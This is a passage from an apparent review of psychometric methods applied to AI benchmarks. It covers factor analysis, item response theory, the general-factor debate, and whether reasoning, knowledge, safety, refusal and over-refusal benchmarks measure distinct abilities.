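In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states beforehand which tests load on which factors and then checks whether the correlations fit. For the example, part of this check can be done by hand. If the correlations come only from A and B, and not from format, the product of the two different-faculty correlations within formats should equal the product of the two across formats, because both products contain the same four loadings and the same correlation between factors. The actual products are far apart, at .60 × .60 = .36 and .45 × .45 = .20. The corresponding check for a model with two format factors compares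 .55 × .50 = .28 with .20. That model does not fit exactly either, but it comes closer.

The obvious next step is to fit a statistical model with factors for both faculties and formats. With four tests, this model has no unique solution, because it has ten quantities to estimate (eight loadings and two correlations between factors) and only six observed correlations. Larger tables remove that problem, but Marsh and colleagues report that such models often fail to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data built to fit them.

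### Item response theory

Factor analysis usually starts from total scores, while item response theory starts from answers to individual questions. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73 percent if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88 percent if it is two units above.

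In this version, two models that take the same items and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate. More elaborate versions also let items differ in discrimination, which is how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy may then receive different estimates because they missed different items. "Ability" therefore means something slightly different in each version.

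The theory rests on two assumptions that matter for separability. The first is that performance on all the items depends on a single trait. The second is that, once a model's ability is known, its success on one item doesn't help predict its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that some AI benchmarks may not meet the second assumption. For example, if a benchmark asks five questions about one passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss all five.

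Desai and colleagues turn the first assumption into a test by fitting two statistical models to each pair of benchmarks. One gives each AI model a single ability θ for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate ability for each. Before fitting, they cut the larger benchmark to the size of the smaller one and hide 20 percent of the answers. They then score each statistical model on the hidden answers by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. They repeat this with ten random choices of hidden answers and average the results. Hiding answers matters because the statistical model with more abilities is more flexible and can more closely match the answers used to fit it.

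If separate abilities predict no better than a shared one, the pair gives no evidence of two traits. If they predict better, the benchmarks may measure different faculties, but they may also use different formats, or one of them may have leaked into training data. Two reasoning benchmarks could show the same advantage, so it is more useful to test whether the advantage is larger for pairs with different labels than for pairs with the same label. A shared ability also cannot represent a trade-off in which models that do well on one test do badly on the other, so Desai and colleagues reverse the scores of some safety benchmarks before fitting.

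Few other studies make this comparison. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), most work on language models uses standard item response models and rarely explores fully multidimensional ones. Most of these studies thus assume a single ability instead of testing whether there is more than one. Multidimensional models require further choices, such as whether one ability can make up for another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person, which someone can do by face or by voice.

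### What changes when the test-takers are models

Psychologists developed these tools for large groups of people who each answer a modest number of questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks typically have fewer test-takers and far more items, and that the models' abilities may be skewed or form clusters. Any of these differences can make the results misleading if researchers apply the tools unchanged.

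With only 50 models in the invented example, the failure of Campbell and Fiske's third condition could easily be chance. Even if the models were fully independent, the 95 percent interval around the correlation of .55 would run from .32 to .72, and the one around .60 from .39 to .75. Campbell and Fiske considered sampling error appreciable in their own data on 124 people. Adding test items doesn't solve the problem, because it makes each model's score more precise without adding models.

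The best remedy is to test more models, and shorter tests would make that cheaper. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 192 models and eight benchmarks, reports that about ten well-chosen items can replace several of the full benchmarks and cut the cost by 97 to 99 percent. Researchers who cannot add models can choose a few comparisons in advance and average over many pairs of tests, as Marsh and colleagues do.

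Models from the same family are not independent cases. In the extreme case, if 50 models came from ten families of five and every model in a family scored identically, the data would contain only ten independent cases. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .55 would then run from −.12 to .88.

The usual remedy, which Hou and colleagues applied to CogBattery, is to resample whole families. The analyst draws families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Each time a family is drawn, all its models are included, so a family drawn twice counts twice. The analyst recalculates the correlation, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Desai and colleagues do this for their correlations, with 53 models from 31 families. For their comparison of shared and separate abilities,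 they resample items instead, so those intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of models.

Resampling gives a more realistic interval but doesn't change the estimate. A developer with twelve models in the sample still has twelve times the influence of a developer with one, unless the analyst weights the families or picks one model from each. The method also doesn't account for links between families, such as when one company trains its model on the output of another company's model.

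Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. The chapter *Computational Typology* (2025) addresses it with a hierarchical model that estimates one correlation across language families and another within them. For two grammatical features, affixes and adpositions (words such as "in" or "on"), the chapter finds a clear correlation across families but cannot tell whether one exists within them. The distinction would be useful for AI too, because two faculties might correlate across developers when some have more money and better data, yet vary independently among one developer's models.

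When many models score near the maximum on a test, as on Cacioli's magnitude questions, the scores have little room to vary, so two closely related faculties can look separate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* argues more generally that correlations appear only when a test's items vary enough in difficulty to spread out the test-takers' scores.

Desai and colleagues drop a benchmark when the gap between the best model and the median one is less than 5 percent of the possible score range. This rule removes four of their 56 benchmarks. It is sensible for comparing strong models, but it may discard tests that still separate weak ones. Another option is a Wright map, which places item difficulty and model ability on the same scale. If most items lie far below the models, the test needs harder items. Careful item selection can also help. Zhou, Huang and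 colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, found various shortcomings in how well the benchmarks measure, and built smaller ones that agreed better with human preferences.

Leaked test items can raise or lower the correlation between benchmarks. If two benchmarks leaked into the same training data, models that memorised one will tend to have memorised the other, so their scores will correlate even if the benchmarks test different capabilities. If only one leaked, its correlation with an uncontaminated test of the same capability will fall. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models correctly guessed hidden answer options more than half the time on benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

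Private or newly written items are the best protection against models having seen the test in training. For a public benchmark, evaluators can write a fresh version and check whether it correlates with other tests in the same way as the old one. They can also look for groups of items that a model gets right unexpectedly often given its overall ability. This requires the model's answers to individual items, which many published results omit. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation requires such data.

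**Prompts and formats.** A small change in instructions can determine whether a model's answers can be scored. Desai and colleagues asked a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, to label online comments true or false. When the prompt included no examples and didn't specify an answer format, nearly all the responses were impossible to score. Adding a one-line instruction to answer only "True" or "False" made nearly all of them usable. Adding examples instead made most answers usable, but the examples were evenly split between the two labels and pushed the model's answers toward the same split, even though about 89 percent of the correct labels were "False".

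Refusals cause a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Its low score is therefore a poor measure of what it knows. A correlation between scores on WMDP and another knowledge test would partly reflect which models refuse.

To detect such problems, Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an older benchmark collection that uses different prompts. The average correlation was .25 on four benchmarks that require an exact written answer, so they excluded those benchmarks. It was .74 on the other ten shared benchmarks. These figures are rough because only three models appear in both datasets. A stronger remedy is to give every test with several prompts, average the scores, and report how many answers were unusable. Researchers can also treat the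 prompt as a method in Campbell and Fiske's sense and include it in the matrix.

**AI models have no defined population.** A psychologist can at least try to draw a random sample of adults in a country. Nobody has a comparable list of AI models, so researchers test the ones they can download or afford, and their choice of models affects the correlations between tests. The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, wide enough to allow the size effect Kearns warns about. A study of ten leading models might find much weaker correlations between the same tests, and both results could be correct for their samples.

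Researchers can respond by stating how they chose the models and repeating the analysis in subgroups. Desai and colleagues split their sample into 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The ninth had the same direction in both but became too uncertain to count. This is good evidence that the results do not come only from older models, but the next generation may not follow the same pattern.

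### The *Coordinates of Capability* proposal

Sakhawat and colleagues adapt Campbell and Fiske's matrix to language models. The methods in their matrix are changes to the prompt, such as rewording it, translating it or giving the model a persona. They represent each answer as a point in a space where answers with similar meanings lie close together. They then define nine metrics as distances, ranges or rates. Paraphrase instability, for instance, is the average distance between a model's answers to reworded prompts and the centre of those answers.

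The most useful idea is to measure one prompt effect against another. The linguistic divergence score divides the average distance between a model's answers in different languages by how far its answers move when the prompt is reworded in a baseline language. Suppose the English and French answers lie 2 units apart. If rewording the English prompt also moves the answers by 2 units, the score is 1, and changing the language has no more effect than rewording. If rewording moves them by only half a unit, the score is 4, and changing the language has four times the effect. Evaluators could use similar ratios to decide which prompt changes to include in a matrix.

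The proposal remains untested. Sakhawat and colleagues report no new model scores, and the cells of their matrix contain the names of metrics, whereas Campbell and Fiske's contain correlations. They assign the metrics to three dimensions (instability, position and coverage) and describe these as orthogonal, or independent, which Campbell and Fiske's conditions did not require. Yet the paper cites an earlier finding that political slant, a measure of position, correlates −.41 with pluralism, a measure of coverage. The paper also allows the dimensions to correlate in particular samples, so it is unclear what result would count against them.

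Some of the metrics will also correlate because of how Sakhawat and colleagues define them. Linguistic divergence is divided by paraphrase instability, so a model whose answers start to vary less when prompts are reworded will score higher on divergence, even if its answers in different languages stay equally far apart. A study that filled in the matrix would have to separate these built-in correlations from real ones.

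The framework explicitly excludes formal logic, arithmetic and computer code, where changing a single character can reverse the meaning of an answer. Most of its metrics measure how steady a model's answers are and which viewpoints it expresses. These are closer to propensities than to capabilities, so even a completed matrix would provide little evidence about whether reasoning, metacognition and executive function are separate abilities.

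## Does one general ability account for most differences between models?

Tests of separability check whether some correlations are clearly lower than others, but nearly all correlations between AI benchmarks are high. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was .79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and .68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark would.

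Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on nearly all tests correlate positively, the positive manifold. It led Spearman to propose a general factor in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that human tests correlate at .45 to .50 on average and that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in scores. Other researchers have found a general factor in dogs, deer and orangutans.

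A general factor summarises correlations without explaining them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical regularity ("psychometric g") from a single capacity that would cause it ("psychological g"). Psychologists who accept only the regularity have proposed other causes. According to Thomson's sampling theory (1916), each test draws on a sample of many small processes. Suppose there are 100 independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = .50. This matches the average correlation between tests in humans, even though the example includes no general ability. Another theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities strengthen each other as they develop. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier.

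### The first studies of models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 HELM tasks. The average correlation between tasks was .56, and three factors gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. These factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variation respectively.

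Those labels may not accurately describe what the factors measure. Two models from OpenAI's InstructGPT series scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two models account for more than three-quarters of the variation in reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other models. Most tasks on the language-modelling factor are scored on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The other tasks are scored differently, so this factor may reflect the scoring method as much as an ability.

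The three-factor model also fitted poorly. Its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed correlations, was .26, and researchers usually want it below .10. A Bayesian analysis, which is more reliable with small samples, found three similar factors, but it used the same 29 AI models.

Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The correlations between the tests were all positive and averaged .73. A statistical model with the four abilities under a general factor failed because it produced impossible negative variances. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor that combined reading and knowledge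 fitted acceptably. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation.

The choice of tests probably explains some of its strength, since nine of the twelve came from MMLU. Model scores also contain less noise than human scores, partly because a model can answer hundreds of questions without tiring. Among the six tests with 52 items or fewer, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of .63, which is lower but still above the human figure.

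In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto looked for a compact summary of ability to help forecast performance. They analysed scores on eight benchmarks from 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) in 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, this method doesn't separate out the noise in each test. The first component captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 percent.

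Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same compute, which is why Ruan and colleagues could put very different models on one scale.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar result in a more recent sample. It analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above .76 on that factor.

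### Removing the general factor

One way to look for narrower abilities is to remove general ability from the scores and see which tests still correlate. A partial correlation does this for two tests at a time. Suppose that two tests correlate at .60 with each other, and at .75 and .70 with a measure of general ability. If general ability were all they had in common, they would correlate at .75 × .70 = .525. The partial correlation takes the remaining .075 and rescales it by the variation that general ability leaves unexplained in each test:

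(.60 − .75 × .70) / √((1 − .75²)(1 − .70²)) = .075 / .472 ≈ .16

Most of the original correlation has disappeared. The remaining .16 could reflect a narrower ability, a shared format or chance. With 50 independent models, its 95 percent interval would run from about −.13 to .42.

The result also depends on how reliable the general measure is. If its reliability were .80, its correlations with the two tests would be .84 and .78 after correcting for its noise. General ability alone would then predict a correlation of .66 between the tests (.84 × .78). This is higher than the observed .60, so the partial correlation would turn negative. Small partial correlations are therefore weak evidence unless the general measure is very reliable.

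Another problem is that removing a general score computed from the same few tests can itself make the remaining correlations negative. Krakauer took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks and removed the first component, which captured 90 percent of the variation. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, which alone forces an average correlation of about −.25.

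The pairs that stayed positive are more informative because they suggest that some narrower structure exists. MATH, a set of competition problems, still correlated at .59 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GSM8K correlated at .53 with HumanEval, a coding test. However, this evidence comes from 19 models and a tenth of the variation.

### Controlling for model size

Kearns controlled for model size instead of a general score. He used 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face, and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The subtasks cover skills such as detecting sarcasm, working out dates and tracking objects as people swap them. Scores on the subtasks correlated with each other at .64 on average.

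For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters. He then correlated how far models scored above or below the curve on one subtask with how far they did on others. The average correlation fell to .48. Size therefore explains part of the positive correlations between subtasks, but among models of similar size, those that do well on one subtask still tend to do well on others.

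Kearns next fitted four factor models, each with five factors. Two used raw scores and two used scores transformed to match the S-shaped curve. The transformation stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale. Ignoring lucky guesses, a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts for nearly four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. One factor model of each kind also included the AI models' size as an influence on the factors.

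| Scores | Size included | RMSEA | Largest factors, as shares of communal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | .088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | .089 | Not reported |
| Transformed | No | .062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | .068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

In the simplest statistical model, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the communal variance, which is the variation that the subtasks share. In the model that Kearns prefers, which includes both the transformation and model size, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 percent. Kearns concludes that model size created the illusion of a dominant factor.

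The table suggests instead that the split comes mostly from the transformation, which produced almost the same split on its own. Adding size then changed the shares by only one percentage point. A general factor could also still underlie the split, because Kearns's method allows factors to correlate and the three largest all rise with model size.

The fit statistics are also inconclusive. Adding size to the statistical model improved two measures that weigh fit against the number of parameters. For the transformed scores, one of them, the Akaike information criterion, fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). This shows that size helps predict scores, which nobody disputes. Measures of absolute fit became slightly worse. The comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect and .95 counts as excellent, fell from .984 to .978.

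Kearns also tested whether his factors predict performance on new tasks better than principal components do. He held out each subtask in turn, fitted its relationship to the factors on the lowest 80 percent of scores, and predicted the highest 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.156 with his factors, 1.473 with principal components and 3.561 with model size alone. His factors did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .637). About 70 percent of the average gain came from one subtask, Temporal sequences.

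### An ability, a trace of training, or an effect of the sample?

Kearns is right that size and the general factor are closely connected. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of .54 between parameter count and their general factor. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard Kearns used and linked about 40 percent of the variation in scores to size.

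However, a factor that is related to size can still be an ability. If larger models are better at most things because size gives them a real general ability, controlling for size removes part of that ability, just as controlling for age would remove most of the real difference in vocabulary between six-year-olds and adults. Parameter count also measures scale incompletely. Two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of data, so the correlation of .48 that remained in Kearns's data could still partly reflect differences in the amount of training.

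Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways a general factor could arise. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own data and training, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

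Whether the general ability is deep or contingent matters for forecasting. If it is deep, progress in mathematics should also improve abilities that developers have neglected, but if it is contingent, those abilities could stay weak even as the overall score rises.

Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world. The first component captured about half of the variation in its data, and a second was of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the second component tended to be strong at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and weak at video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The analysis covers models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may differ.

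Training can also move abilities in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if one general ability accounts for most differences between models. In the 2023 study by Burnell, Hao and colleagues, instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) correlated at .44 with reasoning and −.50 with language modelling. That comparison did not control for other differences between the models, but training a model to give helpful answers could plausibly make it worse at imitating ordinary text.

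Ilić and Gignac ask whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. A model may do well on many tests because it can solve unfamiliar problems, or because its training covered the material. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for it.

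The choice of models can also produce a general factor. Suppose half the models in a sample are older and average 30 percent on each of two tests, while the other half are newer and average 80 percent. If scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points within each generation, the tests will correlate at about .86 across the whole sample, even if they are uncorrelated within each generation. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations may reflect this effect, since some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025.

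To test how much release dates matter, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay from it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, so steady progress over time explains only a small part of that share.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92 percent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among four models released from September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Four unrelated tests given to four models would typically produce a first component with roughly 60 percent of the variance, so the later figure is almost no evidence of whether a general factor existed.

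Related models are a particular concern on public leaderboards because many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues point out. Ilić and Gignac got similar results with samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which suggests that obvious duplicates did not create their general factor. But they judged similarity in the smallest sample by names and parameter counts, so models with different names could still share a base model.

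The studies are good evidence that the general factor is not just a side effect of model size or release date, but they provide much less evidence about its cause. A single ability, broad training, or overlapping processes of the kind Thomson described could each produce these correlations.

### Epoch AI's single scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a practical application of the general factor. As of June 2026, it combined scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

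The index works like item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and an S-shaped curve converts a model's index into an expected score. The procedure estimates the indexes, difficulties and slopes together. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks show which benchmarks are harder, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same one.

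This method assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability. If model A has a higher index than model B, the curves predict that A will do better on every benchmark. When B does better on one, that result counts as error, even if B has a real strength there. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low index despite being very capable in its field.

The index also assumes that general capability means much the same thing from year to year. Krakauer's data offer some support for this. As he added newer models to his four-benchmark analysis, the weights in the first component barely changed. With GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, the largest shift came when he added DeepSeek V3, and it was 6.4 degrees, which changes the weights only slightly. But his data end in 2025, and the current index covers later models and a wider range of tasks.

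Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with an overall index of 160. This difference helps users spot a likely strength, but it doesn't show that mathematics is a separate ability. That would require models that do better than their overall index predicts on some mathematics benchmarks to do so on others too.

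### Why narrower abilities can survive a strong general factor

A dominant general factor can coexist with real differences between abilities. For example, two reasoning tests and two knowledge tests might all load .80 on general ability and .40 on a narrower ability, either reasoning or knowledge, with all three abilities independent of each other. Two tests of the same narrower ability would then correlate at .80² + .40² = .80, compared with .80² = .64 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

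The first component captures 77 percent of the variation in these scores, similar to the figures from real models. The dimension that separates reasoning from knowledge captures 13 percent and has an eigenvalue of .52. An analyst using parallel analysis would discard a dimension that small and report a single factor, even though the example contains two narrower abilities by design.

With ten tests of each ability and the same loadings, the eigenvalue of the dimension that separates the abilities rises to 1.8, and parallel analysis would keep it in a sample of several hundred models. The number of factors a study finds therefore depends partly on how many tests of each ability it includes. The *ADELE technical blog* makes a similar point about breadth when it attributes the conflict between the three factors found in 2023 and Ilić and Gignac's general factor to unmet preconditions of factor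 analysis. Psychology tasks can also yield a strong shared dimension, such as the one in CogBattery, which is related to model scale.

The narrower abilities matter most when models are close in general ability. In the example, among models with the same general ability, two tests of the same narrower ability still correlate at .16/.36 = .44, while tests of different narrower abilities do not correlate. Someone choosing between leading models with similar overall scores would learn little from the general factor but could learn something useful from the separate reasoning and knowledge scores.

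*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor in Hugging Face leaderboard scores, but GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, shared some variation that this factor didn't explain. The paper attributes this to both tests relying on knowledge. Both are also multiple-choice, so the format could contribute too.

Hardy and colleagues compared structures more directly by fitting six of them to answers from the leaderboard's six benchmarks. They favour a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and on a separate factor for its benchmark. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was .05, compared with .06 for a general factor alone and .09 for six unrelated benchmark factors.

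They also tested how well each structure separated right from wrong answers in held-out data. The bifactor model scored .95 on a scale where .5 is chance, and the general factor alone scored .90. Benchmarks therefore contain information that a single general score misses. But six unrelated factors also scored .95, so the case for including a general factor is based on the correlations between benchmarks, not on better prediction.

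The extra factors in this analysis cannot yet be interpreted as abilities, because each covers only one benchmark and could reflect that benchmark's format or prompts.

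## Do benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge and safety measure different things?

Researchers need several benchmarks with the same label to tell an ability apart from the peculiarities of a single test. Desai and colleagues collected 56 benchmarks, enough to compare whole groups. Seventeen test capabilities under four labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 test safety under seven (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour). They dropped eight benchmarks that ranked models unreliably and used the other 48 in the main analyses.

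### Grouping and comparing the benchmarks

Desai and colleagues started with the phrase each benchmark's creators used for what they were measuring. If HELM had already categorized a benchmark, they kept that category. They sorted the rest by grouping similar phrases. For example, the SG-Bench paper describes one of its tasks as a test of "safety discrimination capabilities", and the Aegis paper calls its dataset a "content safety dataset". Desai and colleagues labeled both "safety detection".

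Some of the groups are very broad. The unsafe behaviour group, for example, combines questions about hazardous knowledge with tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of tendencies that might make advanced AI dangerous. A model could answer questions about pathogens accurately and rarely flatter users, so low correlations between scores in this group would not be surprising.

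The figures within and between labels are average Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks rank the 53 models, regardless of how far apart the models' scores are.

The item-level test checks whether separate traits predict hidden answers better than one shared trait. It covered the 37 benchmarks whose individual answers are scored only as right or wrong. A gain of .011 from separate traits means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, predictions based on separate traits rank the right answer above the wrong one in about 11 more pairs.

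### Reasoning and knowledge

Among capability benchmarks, sharing a label made no difference. With summarisation left out, pairs with the same label correlated no more strongly on average than pairs with different labels, and this held for both older and newer models. The item-level results are similar:

| Labels of the two benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | .002 |
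| Reasoning and reasoning | .016 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | .011 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | .010 |
| Refusal and refusal | .021 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | .062 |

Mixed pairs, with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, gained less from separate traits than pairs of reasoning benchmarks did. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct in these data, the mixed pairs should have gained more than pairs with the same label. The knowledge benchmarks are nearly interchangeable, but the reasoning benchmarks differ from each other at least as much as they differ from the knowledge benchmarks.

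Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from the scores, and they acknowledge that it may drive performance on many benchmarks. General ability raises correlations both within and between labels, so a sizeable narrower ability should still leave a gap between the two averages. They could miss a small narrower ability, though, because they treat any gap below .05 as a failure to separate. If every test loaded .95 on general ability and .20 on a narrower ability specific to its label, tests with the same label would correlate at .94 and tests with different labels at .90. General ability could plausibly dominate to that extent, because their models range so widely in size.

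The testing conditions may also have made reasoning look more like knowledge. Desai and colleagues limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (words or word fragments), so a model that does not reason privately before answering could not write out the steps for a logic question from the law school admission test. The finding applies mainly to quick answers, and reasoning might be easier to separate from knowledge when models can reason at length.

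The benchmarks overlap in content too. MedQA is labeled a knowledge benchmark, but its questions come from medical board exams, which test clinical decisions as well as facts. If half the questions in every benchmark required facts and half required inference, total scores would rank models alike on all the benchmarks, even if the two abilities were entirely separate. The item-level analysis cannot detect such a mixture because it assumes that a single trait governs each benchmark.

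Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) audits individual questions, allowing each to depend on several traits. Wiggers, writing for Hugging Face, reports that it found two stable dimensions, safety and general reasoning, in results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks. This supports a broad division between safety and capability. But the benchmarks covered only reasoning and safety, so the result provides little evidence about whether knowledge is separate from reasoning.

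Summarisation was the only capability that was distinct from the others in the study by Desai and colleagues, but only two benchmarks tested it. Both use news articles, and they are the study's only capability benchmarks scored with ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference summary. A model that writes a good summary in its own words can score badly. Summarisation may therefore have looked distinct because of how it was scored.

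### Weak agreement among safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks with the same label correlated .29 less on average than capability benchmarks with the same label. Correlations within refusal, safety detection and bias varied widely, and many were near or below zero. Using separate traits also helped more for safety benchmarks with the same label, with an average gain of .032, compared with .012 for capability benchmarks.

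Weak agreement between benchmarks in the same category is a failure of convergent validity, while the overlap between reasoning and knowledge is a failure of discriminant validity. A model that does well on one knowledge benchmark will probably do well on others, so its score supports a general conclusion, even though a reasoning score might add no further information. A good score on one bias benchmark, however, may not predict the score on another.

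An evaluator can merge two labels that are poorly separated, but merging would not make weakly related tests under the same label agree. To fix that, the evaluator has to divide the label into narrower ones or find out which tests are faulty.

Some of the weak agreement probably comes from conflicting definitions. The bias benchmarks include DecodingTrust-Fair, which penalises models whose answers differ between demographic groups, and a benchmark of "difference awareness", which rewards models for treating groups differently when the situation calls for it. Behaviour that raises one score could lower the other. Desai and colleagues also ran the difference-awareness benchmark with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the question) telling models to ignore protected characteristics, so its scores may partly reflect how strictly models followed that instruction.

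Benchmarks can also disagree because of grading. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), two language models graded the same answers from 21 open models. Their estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests correlated at .990, but their estimates of how often it gave harmful answers correlated at only .356. For Llama-3.1-8B, one grader rated .11 percent of answers harmful and the other 1.12 percent. The graders disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. Many models gave almost no harmful answers, which also limits the correlation. Even so, two benchmarks with different graders could rank models differently while testing the same behaviour.

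Weak agreement is not necessarily a defect. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate with one another. A bias score could likewise combine several unrelated problems. But an Apgar score requires checking all five signs, while a company that reports one bias benchmark may have checked only one problem.

Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour are also hard to separate from capability benchmarks. Their average correlation, ignoring sign, was .04 higher with capability benchmarks than with safety benchmarks under other labels. Ren and others had already found strong links between many safety benchmarks and general capability.

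Safety scores are probably related to general ability for different reasons on different benchmarks. ETHICS, for example, is meant to test knowledge of ethics, so a link with other knowledge tests is expected. WMDP counts hazardous knowledge against a model, so more knowledgeable models tend to get worse safety scores. Controlling for general ability would show whether the benchmarks under each safety label still have something in common.

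### Refusal and over-refusal

The clearest separation in the data is between refusal and over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should decline. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that look risky, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark gained .062 from separate traits, more than any other combination of labels, so a refusal score cannot replace an over-refusal score.

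Benchmark scores can diverge without measuring different abilities. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones, with an average correlation of −.42 between the two scores. If models differed only in how readily they refuse, the most cautious would have the best refusal scores and the worst over-refusal scores, and that single difference would explain both.

A single shared trait cannot represent such a trade-off unless one set of scores is reversed. Desai and colleagues mention reversing scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour but not for over-refusal, so the trade-off could account for much of the .062.

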